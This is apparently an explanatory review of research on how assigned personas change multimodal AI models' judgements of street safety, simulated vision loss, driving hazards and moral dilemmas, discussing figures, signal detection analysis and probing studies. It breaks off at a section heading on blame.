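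The models also explain their decisions, which can help researchers find problems. Mooi read o3's explanations and saw that it relied on exact distances, which fitted its weak response to relative speed. But an explanation can be wrong about what the car will do. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, tested MindDrive, a model trained to drive, and found that its stated decision contradicted its planned path in the vast majority of frames. Training their own system to make the two agree reduced such contradictions to 1.8%. For the merging models, researchers could compare each M or Y with the accelerations that followed it.

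Purpose-trained driver models learn behaviour from recordings of traffic. In one common approach, developers break recorded journeys into short movements and train a network to predict the next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings contain differences between drivers, so nobody has to describe them in a prompt. But such a model needs a lot of data, and one that predicts recorded journeys well can still drift away from realistic behaviour in a closed loop, where its earlier predictions affect the situations it faces next.

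Some purpose-trained models aim to drive better than people rather than imitate them. *DriveZero* (2026) presents scenes in which a human driver hesitated or stayed stopped on a clear road, while the trained model drove on smoothly at a safe distance from others. A passenger might prefer the model's driving, but a simulation of human traffic also has to include the hesitation.

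## Does the assigned observer change the verdict on the same image?

Telling a model who is looking at a street can change its verdict on the same image. This effect can be much larger than that of naming a driving style, which barely changed a simulated car's speed. Its size depends on the model, the question and the wording. Assigning an observer seems mostly to lower the model's threshold for answering "unsafe", but the published figures don't prove this.

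### The same streets under eleven personas

The main evidence comes from Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Urban Safety Perception Through the Lens of Large Multimodal Models*. They gave four multimodal models 1,530 street photographs from 56 cities and had them label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe" and give three keywords as reasons. The photographs come from Place Pulse 2.0, a collection for which online volunteers compared pairs of streets and chose the one that looked safer. An algorithm turned those choices into a score for each photograph.

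The no-role prompt asked for a judgement "from an individual perspective". The persona prompts opened with a role, such as "Assume the role of a female person". Each model judged every photograph twice under every prompt. GPT-5.1 judged 24.5% of the scenes unsafe when assigned the role of a man and 46.5% when assigned the role of a woman.

This table gives the percentage of scenes called unsafe, with every city counting equally:

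| Assigned observer | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Man | 24.5 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Woman | 46.5 | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.6 |
| Young person | 29.5 | 26.6 | 43.1 | 21.6 |
| Middle-aged person | 24.4 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 10.6 |
| Elderly person | 41.3 | 33.7 | 43.0 | 8.9 |

All four models called more scenes unsafe when assigned the role of a woman than that of a man, but the effect of age varied. The elderly persona was more fearful than the young one in Qwen and GPT-5.1, equally fearful in Gemini and less fearful in LLaVA. An earlier version of the study, which tested only LLaVA 1.6 7B, found that the elderly persona was more fearful. Because LLaVA's result reversed between versions, it probably depends more on details of the set-up than on anything the model has learned about old age.

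Beneduce and colleagues ran the racial and ethnic personas separately, so the no-role figures differ slightly:

| Assigned observer | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 5.9 |
| White | 21.3 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 19.8 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 15.9 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 22.8 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 10.8 |
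| Hispanic or Latino | 23.6 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 13.6 |
| Black | 29.2 | 44.0 | 23.4 | 27.6 |
| Native American | 25.1 | 40.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

The Native American persona raised the unsafe rate in every model. The Black persona raised it in three and lowered it slightly in Gemini. With the white persona, the rate stayed within about three points of the no-role rate in every model.

These effects shrank in a further experiment, in which each of 36 personas combined a race, a gender and an age. GPT-5.1's gap between women and men averaged 6.6 points instead of 22. LLaVA had called 43.9% of scenes unsafe as a Native American, but with a gender and an age added, it never called more than 3.2% unsafe. This experiment was run only once per model, but the two runs of the main experiment differed far too little for chance to explain such a drop. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect of "Native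 American" or "woman" in one prompt and assume it will be the same in others.

### The default observer

Without a role, the four models answered most like the male persona, giving the same label as it did to 94% to 97% of the photographs. Among the age personas, they usually matched the middle-aged one most closely. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the default is not neutral and behaves most like a male, middle-aged observer, and on average like a white one.

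Part of this agreement follows from the overall rates. If GPT-5.1 calls 18.7% of scenes unsafe without a role and 46.5% as a woman, the two sets of answers must differ on at least 27.8% of the photographs. A persona that hardly changes the overall rate can agree with the default much more often. Naming a man may add little that the model associates with danger, so the default answers could resemble a man's even if the model does not represent the observer as a man by default.

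Beneduce and colleagues also tested two larger versions of LLaVA, and the largest was an exception to the pattern. It rated 14.9% of scenes unsafe without a role, 9.0% in the role of a man and 12.3% in the role of a woman, so its default rate was closer to the woman's.

The persona prompts differ from the no-role prompt in their opening sentence and also in an added instruction to consider how someone of that gender, age or background would perceive the area. This doesn't affect the comparison between man and woman, where only the gender changes. But all three age personas raised the unsafe rate in all four models, and so did the male persona in every model except Qwen, where the rise was too small to be reliable. Some of that increase may come from the added instruction. A fairer baseline would include an instruction to consider how "a person" would perceive the area.

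Every model also called far fewer scenes unsafe than were labeled unsafe in the human data. GPT-5.1 without a role called 18.7% of scenes unsafe, compared with 51.0% in the human data. But no volunteer called a street unsafe. Beneduce and colleagues created the labels by splitting the volunteers' scores at the median, which makes about half the photographs "unsafe" however dangerous the streets are. The gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.1 underestimates danger.

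All four models agreed on "safe" for about 1,055 photographs, about 370 of which had the human label "unsafe". They agreed on "unsafe" for about 85, fewer than two of which had the human label "safe". Nearly all the shared errors were scenes just below the median. The models seem to rank the scenes similarly to the volunteers but to use a lower cutoff for "safe".

### A lower threshold or better detection

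Beneduce and colleagues also interpret the persona effects as mostly a shift in the response criterion. They ranked the 56 cities by unsafe rate under each prompt and correlated each ranking with the no-role ranking. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini, 0.94 for Qwen, 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and 0.74 for LLaVA. When a persona changed an answer, the change was mostly from "safe" to "unsafe" and rarely the reverse.

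Signal detection theory describes how a shift like this works. Suppose that each scene gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, x. Among safe scenes, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among unsafe scenes, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the same. The model answers "unsafe" whenever x is above a threshold t. A hit is an unsafe scene that it calls unsafe, and a false alarm is a safe scene that it calls unsafe:

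hits = 1 − Φ(t − 1)

false alarms = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With the threshold at 1.0, the hit rate is 1 − Φ(0) = 50% and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1) = 16%. If a role lowers the threshold to 0.4, the hit rate rises to 1 − Φ(−0.6) = 73% and the false-alarm rate to 1 − Φ(0.4) = 34%.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for separating the two abilities, where z is the inverse of Φ:

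sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

In the example, d′ is 1 at both thresholds because the evidence is no better. Only c changes. It falls from 0.5 to −0.1, which means a greater readiness to answer "unsafe".

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If half the scenes are unsafe, the overall unsafe rate rises from 33% to 54%, which is close to the difference between GPT-5.1's man and woman. But the same rise could come about in other ways:

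| | Hits | False alarms | Called unsafe overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the role | 50% | 16% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Lower threshold | 73% | 34% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Better detection as well | 85% | 22% | 54% | 1.8 |
| Worse detection as well | 60% | 47% | 54% | 0.3 |

An overall rate can't distinguish the last three rows. The city rankings help only a little, because averaging over a city's photographs hides many mistakes about individual ones. The reading is also weakest for GPT-5.1 answering as a woman, where the effect is largest. The model's city ranking in that role had a correlation of only 0.77 with its no-role ranking, so the persona changed which cities looked unsafe as well as how many scenes did.

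Scoring each persona against the volunteers' labels would better test whether a role changes the model's ability to detect danger or only its threshold for reporting it. The no-role results imply that GPT-5.1 flagged roughly 31% of the scenes labelled unsafe and 5% of those labelled safe, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. If the role of a woman only lowered the threshold, the model should flag about 67% of the unsafe scenes and 25% of the safe ones. If it flagged more of the unsafe scenes and fewer of the safe ones than that, the role would have improved its detection, at least as these volunteers judged danger.

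*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) measured hits and false alarms in a related experiment. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, of which 37 were unsafe. It flagged 10 of the 37 and none of the others. Zhou then used emotional pictures, none of which showed damaged buildings, to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to fear. With this direction added, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but Zhou's figures imply that it also flagged 10 of the 28 others. The criterion fell by 1.5, and d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.0. Adding a direction for happiness had no significant effect.

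The fearful model needed less evidence and was, if anything, slightly worse at telling the buildings apart. Zhou changed the model's activations rather than its prompt, so assigning a role might work differently. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion of several open models without significantly changing their sensitivity, using questions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. Together, these experiments make it plausible that the personas shift the criterion rather than sensitivity.

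The keywords are harder to interpret. Without a role, Gemini called a street in Tel Aviv safe and listed "pedestrian activity" among its reasons. When asked to answer as a woman, it called the same picture unsafe and listed "lack of pedestrian presence". If the role only lowered the threshold for calling a street unsafe, it shouldn't change whether the model reports people there. But the answer format put the label before the keywords, so the model may have produced reasons to fit a label it had already written. GPT-5.1's answers about a street in San Francisco fit a change in threshold better. It mentioned the scarcity of pedestrians in both roles, but called the street safe as a man and not as a woman.

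### Two studies that found little variation

In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects. They had Qwen3-VL 8B rate 50 urban photographs on a five-step scale from negative (−2) to positive (+2), using 24 personas that each combined a gender, an income level, a political leaning and a personality. They ran each persona 50 times and counted every run as a separate agent, for a total of 1,200, though runs of the same persona mostly gave the same answer.

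| Attribute | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gender | man −0.18, woman −0.18 |
| Income | high −0.04, low −0.32 |
| Politics | progressive −0.13, conservative −0.23 |
| Personality | empathetic −0.08, analytical −0.21, pragmatic −0.25 |

The personas did not make the model's ratings more like human ones. With a persona, about 78% of the model's answers were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with about 65% without a persona and 35% of the human ratings. The model also agreed with the human labels at least as well without a persona as with one on every version of the task. That advantage is uncertain because the test used only 50 photographs. The no-persona prompt also assigned the model a role, "an impartial image annotator".

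*Analyzing Persona Effects in Generated Explanations from Multimodal LLM Agents*, by da Silva, Delgado and colleagues (2026), examines the wording of those same answers plus 100 without a persona, a total of 59,808 annotations. It scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Captions from different personas scored 0.85 to 0.90, while the reasons for the ratings scored 0.44 to 0.70. Reasons differed most by income and hardly at all by gender. A later version of the paper reports the same pattern with a second model, Gemma 4.

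The captions were bound to be similar because the prompt told the model to write them "independently of your persona". Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that a persona changes how a model interprets a scene but not what it reports seeing. Both papers rest largely on the same set of answers, so they count as one experiment on whether personas change verdicts.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured effects differently. If every answer in the five-step study had been −2 or +2, the income difference of 0.28 would mean that about 7 answers in 100 changed from one to the other. That is close to the gender gap of 7.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B in the street-safety study. Da Silva and colleagues call their income effect modest because they compared it with the wide variation between individual answers. Beneduce and colleagues compared averages for the same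 cities, where most of that variation cancels out, so a gap of similar size counts as a large effect.

The two studies still disagree about gender, most likely because they set different tasks. Whether a street is safe for someone depends on who that person is, and writing about women's safety is common enough for a model to have learned to associate gender with safety. Whether a scene is positive or negative depends much less on the viewer's gender.

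Wording probably matters too. The street-safety prompt gave gender as the only attribute and told the model in a separate line to think about it, while the other prompt listed gender as one of four attributes. The smaller gender gap in Beneduce and colleagues' three-attribute personas supports this explanation. The scale may also have contributed, since a yes-or-no question turns a slight change into a different verdict when a scene is near the threshold. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one model both questions about the same photographs, with one attribute and with four.

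### Real groups or stereotypes

Real people also differ in how they see streets, as *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025) reports from a survey. Beneduce and colleagues cite research in which women were more sensitive to isolation, poor lighting and the absence of other people, and the female personas gave the same kinds of reasons. But a stereotype can be right about the direction of a difference and badly wrong about its size. The models' gender gaps ranged from 3.7 to 22.1 points, so they can't all match the real gap.

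The evidence for stereotypes is stronger with race and nationality. When LLaVA was assigned a Native American persona and called an industrial road in Toronto unsafe, its three keywords were "Native American", "Alaska Native" and "Unsafe", none of which describes the road. In the earlier version of the study, personas from Singapore called 20% of scenes unsafe, while personas from Botswana called 40% unsafe. Beneduce and colleagues note that one might expect the reverse, since people from places with more crime or poorer infrastructure could be more used to such streets. The model may have based each persona's fears on its country's reputation.

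Place Pulse 2.0 doesn't have separate labels for women, older people or ethnic groups, so it can't show whether the models represent these groups. Beneduce and colleagues therefore claim only that the models are sensitive to personas.

To test whether a persona reflects the group it represents, researchers would need people who state their age, gender and background to answer the same safe-or-unsafe question about the same photographs. The female persona should predict women's answers to individual photographs better than it predicts men's. It should also beat a simple control that takes the model's ranking of the scenes without a role and lowers the threshold for "unsafe" until the overall unsafe rate matches the women's. If it doesn't, the role has contributed only an overall unsafe rate, which a survey would measure more accurately. Even a persona that passed would give one typical answer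 for a group whose members disagree.

### What this means for a cautious driver

Telling a model "You are a cautious driver" may have the same effect as the female persona in the street-safety study, making it warn more often without getting better at telling hazards from safe scenes. Suppose a model sees 1,000 road scenes, 100 of which contain a hazard, and the role lowers its threshold from 1.0 to 0.4, as in the earlier example. It catches 73 hazards instead of 50, but its false alarms rise from 143 to 310. The share of warnings that are correct falls from about one in four to about one in five.

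This can still be a good trade. Each extra hazard caught costs about seven extra false alarms, which is cheap if the hazard is a child and the false alarm is a moment of gentle braking. If p is the share of scenes with a hazard, the threshold with the lowest expected cost in this example is

t = ½ + ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If hazards appear in one scene out of ten and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t is about 0.4. If a miss is only five or six times as bad, the original threshold of 1.0 is about right.

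The word "cautious" is an unreliable way to set that threshold because nobody knows in advance how much it will change a particular model's verdicts. Changing the assigned role from man to woman moved LLaVA's unsafe rate by 4 points and GPT-5.1's by 22. GPT-4o already flagged nearly every safe frame in the British hazard clips, so making it more cautious could hardly have helped. A developer could instead have the model give each scene a risk score and choose the cut-off using scenes with known outcomes. Better detection requires better evidence, such as a sharper image, or a model that makes better use of the evidence.

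## Does a model given a person's viewpoint see what that person sees?

A model told that it has poor eyesight usually still recognises what is in a clear picture. It may say it is less sure, or give the textbook answer for such a person, but it rarely misses what that person would miss. A persona can lower a model's threshold for calling a street unsafe, as in the street-safety study, without changing the information the model gets from the picture.

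*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Jiawei Chen, 2026) is the most thorough test of this question. It compares personas with real people who have low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss. It mainly tests Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and runs the same tests on several open models.

### Three kinds of answer

In the table, M is the model, x is the original picture and the second item in brackets is the text of the prompt.

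| Kind of answer | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Persona answer, M(x, p) | A clear photo and a persona, such as "your best-corrected visual acuity is 20/165" | The object that this person would name |
| Changed-image answer, M(T(x), p₀) | The photo after a change T, such as a matching blur, and a neutral prompt | The object it recognises |
| Estimate, M(x, q) | The clear photo and a question about a group of people | The share of the group that would answer correctly |

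An acuity of 20/165 means that the person sees at 20 feet what a typical person sees at 165 feet.

Chen also compares each persona with a control that uses only the facts in the persona. For a reader with low vision, the control uses the stated acuity to predict the smallest print the person can read.

### Readers with low vision

The reading test uses measurements of 58 people with low vision from *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision* (Xiong, Lei and colleagues, 2021). Of these, 56 were suitable for Chen's comparison. Each reader has two scores. Letter acuity is the smallest single letter the person can identify, and the reading limit is the smallest print in which they can read sentences. People with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, can often identify single letters at a size where they can't read sentences.

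Chen gave each model a persona with the reader's letter acuity, contrast sensitivity (the ability to see faint differences in brightness) and diagnosis. The model then had to copy 24 sentences as that reader would. Every sentence was equally legible in the image, and the prompt stated its print size as a number, so the test didn't depend on the model's own ability to read small print. It measured whether the model could work out where this reader would fail.

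The three main models copied everything when they had no persona, but with one they mostly stopped at the acuity given in the prompt. Gemini stopped within one eye-chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers. The fact-only rule was wrong by one and a half lines on average, and no persona beat it. With a persona, GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the rule, and Gemini and Claude did slightly worse.

The rule fails for readers whose two scores differ, so a good simulation should do better than the rule on them. The models' departures from the stated acuity had a correlation of at most 0.20 with the readers' real departures, and no correlation was reliably above zero. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts had a correlation of 0.38 on readers whose data weren't used to fit it. The persona text therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use, although a correlation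 of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

In an earlier study, *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples help GPT-4o match people's answers. They asked 40 people with low vision to describe up to 25 pictures and answer multiple-choice questions about objects, colours and quantities. They then had GPT-4o answer as each participant and counted how often it chose the same option.

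| What the prompt contained | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| A sighted assistant's role | 0.59 |
| An unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| The participant's diagnosis | 0.59 |
| The participant's detailed account of their vision | 0.59 |
| Example answers only | 0.59 |
| Vision information and an example with both kinds of answer | up to 0.70 |

When assigned an unspecified vision impairment, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly, while the participants averaged 60%. A model that gets nearly everything right will agree with people about as often as they are right, which explains the agreement of 0.59. Its descriptions were also too good for the vision it was supposed to have. In one, it mentioned possible plates, food, tiles and utensils, which Natalie and colleagues considered implausible.

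Adding one of the participant's answers about another picture made the model more hesitant, and nine examples helped no more than one. But the study had no fact-only control. The participants' scores ranged from 0% to 99%, so a single example reveals a lot about how much a person can see. An agent that always replied "I can't tell" had an agreement of 0.35. The published averages and spreads imply an agreement of at least about 0.7 for an agent that used the better of two fixed strategies for each participant, either always answering as a sighted person or always saying "I can't tell". The example may have helped mainly by showing GPT-4o which strategy better matched the participant.

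Chen found something similar in the reading test. An example showing a sentence at two print sizes, one above the reader's limit and one below it, reduced the model's error, but a simple rule using the same two sizes did at least as well.

### Colour-blind personas

In the Farnsworth D-15 test, a person arranges 15 coloured caps by hue. People with normal colour vision put them in a smooth circle, while colour-blind people confuse certain hues in a pattern that depends on their type of colour blindness. Each persona in Chen's test named a type of colour blindness and the kind of light-sensitive cell that is missing. Each model sorted 20 random layouts per type, and Chen compared the results with the average patterns of 39 colour-blind people.

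| Who or what sorted the caps | Red-blind | Green-blind | Blue-blind | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook order for the named type | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the persona | 7 | 20 | 17 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with the persona | 2 | 20 | 15 | 37 |
| Green-blind order every time | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the persona was red-blind, Claude and Gemini usually ordered the caps as a green-blind person would. They seem to have recalled a familiar pattern of red-green confusion without working out which colours this viewer would confuse. GPT-6 Sol mostly sorted the caps as someone with normal colour vision would, and scored 13. When Chen removed the personas and recoloured the caps to match what people with each type of colour blindness see, all three models scored between 54 and 59.

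Older models mostly ignored such personas. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Ishihara plates, patterns of coloured dots in which people with different colour vision see different numbers. The models could explain colour blindness, but when told to answer as a red-blind or green-blind person, none gave the answer that person would give on more than 24% of plates. GPT-4o scored 90.5% with normal vision and 5.9% as a green-blind person. The 5.9% is one plate in 17, and one of the plates shows the number 12 to everyone, so a model that ignored the persona could get the same score.

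### Viewers who all want the same subtitles

The third group of tests concerns hearing and language instead of sight. Chen took an earlier subtitle study, which had 88 to 94 viewers per task, and made a persona for each viewer from their language, age, gender, hearing and level of English.

In one task, viewers chose which of two versions of a subtitle had the better line break. On average, they chose the version that kept phrases together 72% of the time, but individuals ranged from 23% to 100%. Adding a viewer's persona changed the models' agreement with that viewer by at most 0.2 percentage points. In two of the models, choices varied 8 to 20 times less across personas than across people, and in Claude they did not vary at all.

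The facts in the personas don't predict which line breaks a viewer prefers, so the models could not have inferred individual preferences from them. But a designer who relied on these personas would wrongly conclude that viewers agree with each other. Given ten of a viewer's real choices, a model predicted the other 20 about as well as a simple formula did, with or without the persona.

Differences between groups of people also disappeared in the personas' answers. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers, but every persona preferred two lines. Seven of the comparisons that were fair to the models showed a clear difference between groups of people, and no persona reproduced any of them.

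### Describing blur and showing it

In the reading test, the models could fail simply by misjudging the reader. The blur test removes that difficulty, because Chen could both describe the loss of sight and apply it to the picture. Four people with normal vision had named objects from 16 categories in grey photographs, each shown for a fifth of a second at one of eight levels of blur. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The models got 160 photos per level, either blurred with no persona or clear with a persona stating the matching acuity.

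To compare the models with people, Chen divides one loss of accuracy by the other:

relative effect = change in the model's accuracy ÷ change in people's accuracy.

If blur lowers people's scores by 50 percentage points and a model's by 25, the relative effect is 0.5. A value of 1 means the model's score drops as much as people's do, and 0 means it doesn't drop at all.

When photos were blurred to match a visual acuity of 20/165, people named 59% of the objects and Gemini named 61%. When Gemini saw the clear photos and only read about the blur, it still named 98% to 99%. At the strongest blur, which matched an acuity of 20/940, people did no better than guessing. Models told that they had this acuity still named 84% to 98% of the objects.

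The description had no meaningful effect on accuracy in any of the 14 models. The models' stated confidence fell, but their answers stayed the same. Gemini's results were no different with the prompts from Natalie and colleagues, with eight examples of human answers, or with an instruction to reason step by step. Blurring the photos lowered accuracy in all 14 models. In seven of them, including the three main ones, accuracy fell as much as it did for people.

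The human comparison is limited because it used only four people, all with normal sight, and its conversion from blur to acuity assumes a certain viewing distance. But an error in that conversion would only shift the blur levels along the acuity scale, which couldn't explain why models named nearly everything at every stated acuity.

### What the probes found

A model might represent the described blur internally and still name the object, perhaps because its training strongly rewards correct answers. To check this, Chen used linear probes on the activations of three open models. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher chooses the weights using some photos, then tests the formula on others. If the formula identifies the object in the new photos, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form.

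Chen put the persona before the picture, where it can influence how the model represents the image tokens. The first probe identified the object equally well with and without the blur persona, but it lost most of its accuracy when the photos themselves were blurred.

A second probe measured how blurred a photo was. Its reading rose as real blur increased, but describing the same amount of blur in the persona changed the reading by at most 17% as much as real blur did in Gemma-4-12B, 8% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4% in InternVL3.5-8B. The persona changed the activations, but in a direction almost unrelated to the change that real blur produces.

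The persona also barely changed the models' answer probabilities. In four open models, the correct object had a probability of 0.94 to 0.95 with or without the persona, and 0.05 to 0.10 when the photo was strongly blurred. Chen also checked that the models and probes could respond to text at all. An instruction to name a different object changed 82% to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected it.

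This is good evidence that describing poor sight doesn't remove visual information from these models. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Nobody could run one on the three closed models, but their answers followed the same pattern.

### Estimating an answer and giving it

The models could estimate how blur affects people, even though their persona answers didn't show this effect. When Chen asked the three main models how accurately people with each acuity would name the objects, the estimated loss of accuracy was 80% to 98% of the real loss.

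The difference was even larger with visual illusions. In an earlier experiment, 256 people had made quick choices about ten kinds of illusion, such as which of two lines with arrow-like fins was longer. Sometimes the fins made the right answer look wrong, and sometimes they made it easier. The illusion effect is the error rate in the first case minus the error rate in the second. This table gives each model's effect as a percentage of people's:

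| Model | Its own answers | Its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in opinion surveys. They asked models how a group, such as Democrats, would answer a question. The model either stated the percentage for each option or wrote out 30 individual answers. Compared with the real survey results, the individual answers had 9% to 44% more error than the stated percentages across the five models they compared. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because even a random sample of 30 people won't match the whole group exactly.

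An estimate can therefore be more accurate than a persona, but it can't replace individual answers, because it gives one number for a group and doesn't show which people would fail. It can also be badly wrong. Gemini and GPT-6 Sol predicted almost no effect for one illusion that strongly fools people, and a user without human data would have no way to notice the error.

One persona did produce human-like errors. When Gemini answered as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, and it tended to make mistakes on the pictures that mislead people. The same persona barely changed Claude or GPT-6 Sol.

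Chen calls this recall of a known effect, not perception. The persona left the picture unchanged, and Gemini already had information about how these illusions mislead people. When Gemini answered as a young adult, the illusion effect was almost the same size as its estimate for adults in general. Age personas also failed to reproduce the real differences between age groups. A persona may have worked for illusions and not for blur because an illusion question has an obvious wrong answer to choose, whereas a person who can't make out a blurred object might name almost anything. The explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from Gemini's answers, since its activations were not probed.

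### Where a persona looks

A persona might also direct a model's attention to different parts of a picture. Shin (2026), in *Persona Lenses*, gave models screenshots of web pages with numbered tags and asked them to list where a particular person would look and for how long. The personas in each pair differed in one interest, with one passionate about sports, for example, and the other averse to them.

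The sports fan spent 7.6 percentage points more of the simulated viewing time on the sports section in a 4-billion-parameter model, and 29.6 points more in a 32-billion-parameter model. When Shin removed the topic names from the pages, about 70% of the larger model's effect, measured across several interests, disappeared. That model seems to have relied heavily on matching the word in the persona to the heading on the page.

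The effect was larger when the model first wrote a note about what the person would look at. In the smallest model, the note increased the effect by 28.8 points for sports. But it also made the simulated gaze respond to irrelevant details, such as whether the person liked knitting. In tests on fashion and travel pages, the note changed the smallest model's reported viewing time by 18 and 19 points, while its later layers' attention to those sections hardly changed. Much of the effect was therefore in what the model reported rather than in how it used the picture.

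Traits that affect perception had even smaller effects than interests. In a model with 9 billion parameters, six of these traits had no detectable effect on the list of places looked at, although the personas mostly described the traits correctly when asked. Shin had no eye-tracking records from people who matched the personas, so even the larger effects of interests may not match how interests affect real viewers.

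### A dazzled, elderly or tired driver

None of these experiments involved driving, so applying them to drivers is an inference. The inference is most direct for a dazzled driver, because glare removes information from what the driver sees. In *Impact of Oncoming Headlight Glare With Cataracts*, Hwang, Tuccar-Burak and colleagues (2018) had five people with normal sight drive at night in a simulator, wearing lenses that imitated a mild cataract. The drivers missed 0.5% of pedestrians when there were no oncoming headlights and 6% when there were. If a model were told that headlights were dazzling it, it would probably still report any pedestrian who is clear in the photo.

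Stating the driver's acuity wouldn't solve this. In the same pilot study, participants wearing ordinary blurring lenses matched to the same acuity missed 5% of pedestrians without glare and 6% with it, so two drivers with equal acuity can respond to glare very differently. Lowering the image's contrast the way scattered light does would simulate the driver's vision better.

"Elderly" is harder to turn into an image because it specifies an age, not a particular loss of sight. *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* (Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott, 2026) reports that letter acuity predicts crashes relatively poorly. Contrast sensitivity, visual field width and visual processing speed matter more, and some drivers who have lost part of their visual field compensate by looking around more. If a model relies on acuity, as it did in the reading test, it will misjudge which older drivers are at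 risk. A model assigned the role of an elderly person may also drive more slowly or warn more often, which would look realistic even though the model still noticed every hazard.

Editing a single image can't reproduce tiredness, because tiredness affects timing and eye movements. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, showed hazard videos to 60 taxi drivers, and the sleep-deprived half responded more slowly. *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* found that lack of sleep also changes how often drivers move their eyes, where they look and the pattern their gaze follows. A model that receives the whole frame at once has none of these limits. A developer could delay the model's responses and hide the parts of the road that tired drivers fail to look at, using measurements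 from real drivers to set the delay and choose what to hide.

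## Do models judge differently as participants than as observers?

Models often judge the same event differently when they take part in it than when they watch it. As participants, they tend to shift blame away from themselves and are more easily swayed by arguments. The evidence comes from failed computer tasks, online debates and written dilemmas. Psychologists have asked people to imagine being the passenger or the pedestrian in a crash dilemma, but no published experiment appears to have done the same with a model.

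### People as participants and bystanders

A driver who hits the car in front may blame the wet road, while a bystander may blame the driver's carelessness. Psychologists call this actor-observer asymmetry: people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. A handful of studies made the idea famous in the 1970s, but a 2006 meta-analysis found an average effect of about zero after correcting for unpublished results. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, so the two cancelled out. Crashes are negative events, so the effect may still matter for drivers.

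People's own safety also affects what they want a car to do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that 76% of 182 Americans thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another of their surveys, people imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties at 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Nobody in these surveys answered from a pedestrian's position.

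Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) compared viewpoints in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* by placing 184 people in virtual reality as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. When a car had to hit two pedestrians or drive its two occupants off a cliff, the passengers' odds of preferring the cliff were about a fifth of the observers'. When the alternative to hitting pedestrians was hitting a parked van, nearly everyone chose to endanger the occupants. Viewpoint had no reliable effect on choices between two groups of pedestrians, even for people standing in one of the groups.

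A single line of text can have a similar effect. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, showed 1,390 people simple sketches of a road from above, captioned with a reminder such as "You are the passenger". In all four experiments, people assigned the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those assigned the passenger role were the least willing. People in every role became more willing to save the larger group as the numbers grew.

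These self-protective effects have limits. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked participants to choose between sacrificing one passenger and one pedestrian. The share who would sacrifice the pedestrian was 32.4% in the passenger role, 30.7% among observers and 22.8% in the pedestrian role. Most people in the passenger role still chose to sacrifice themselves, so a model that always saved itself would imitate them poorly. Time pressure had a larger effect than role. When participants had to answer quickly, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% when they had time to think.

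### Who gets the blame

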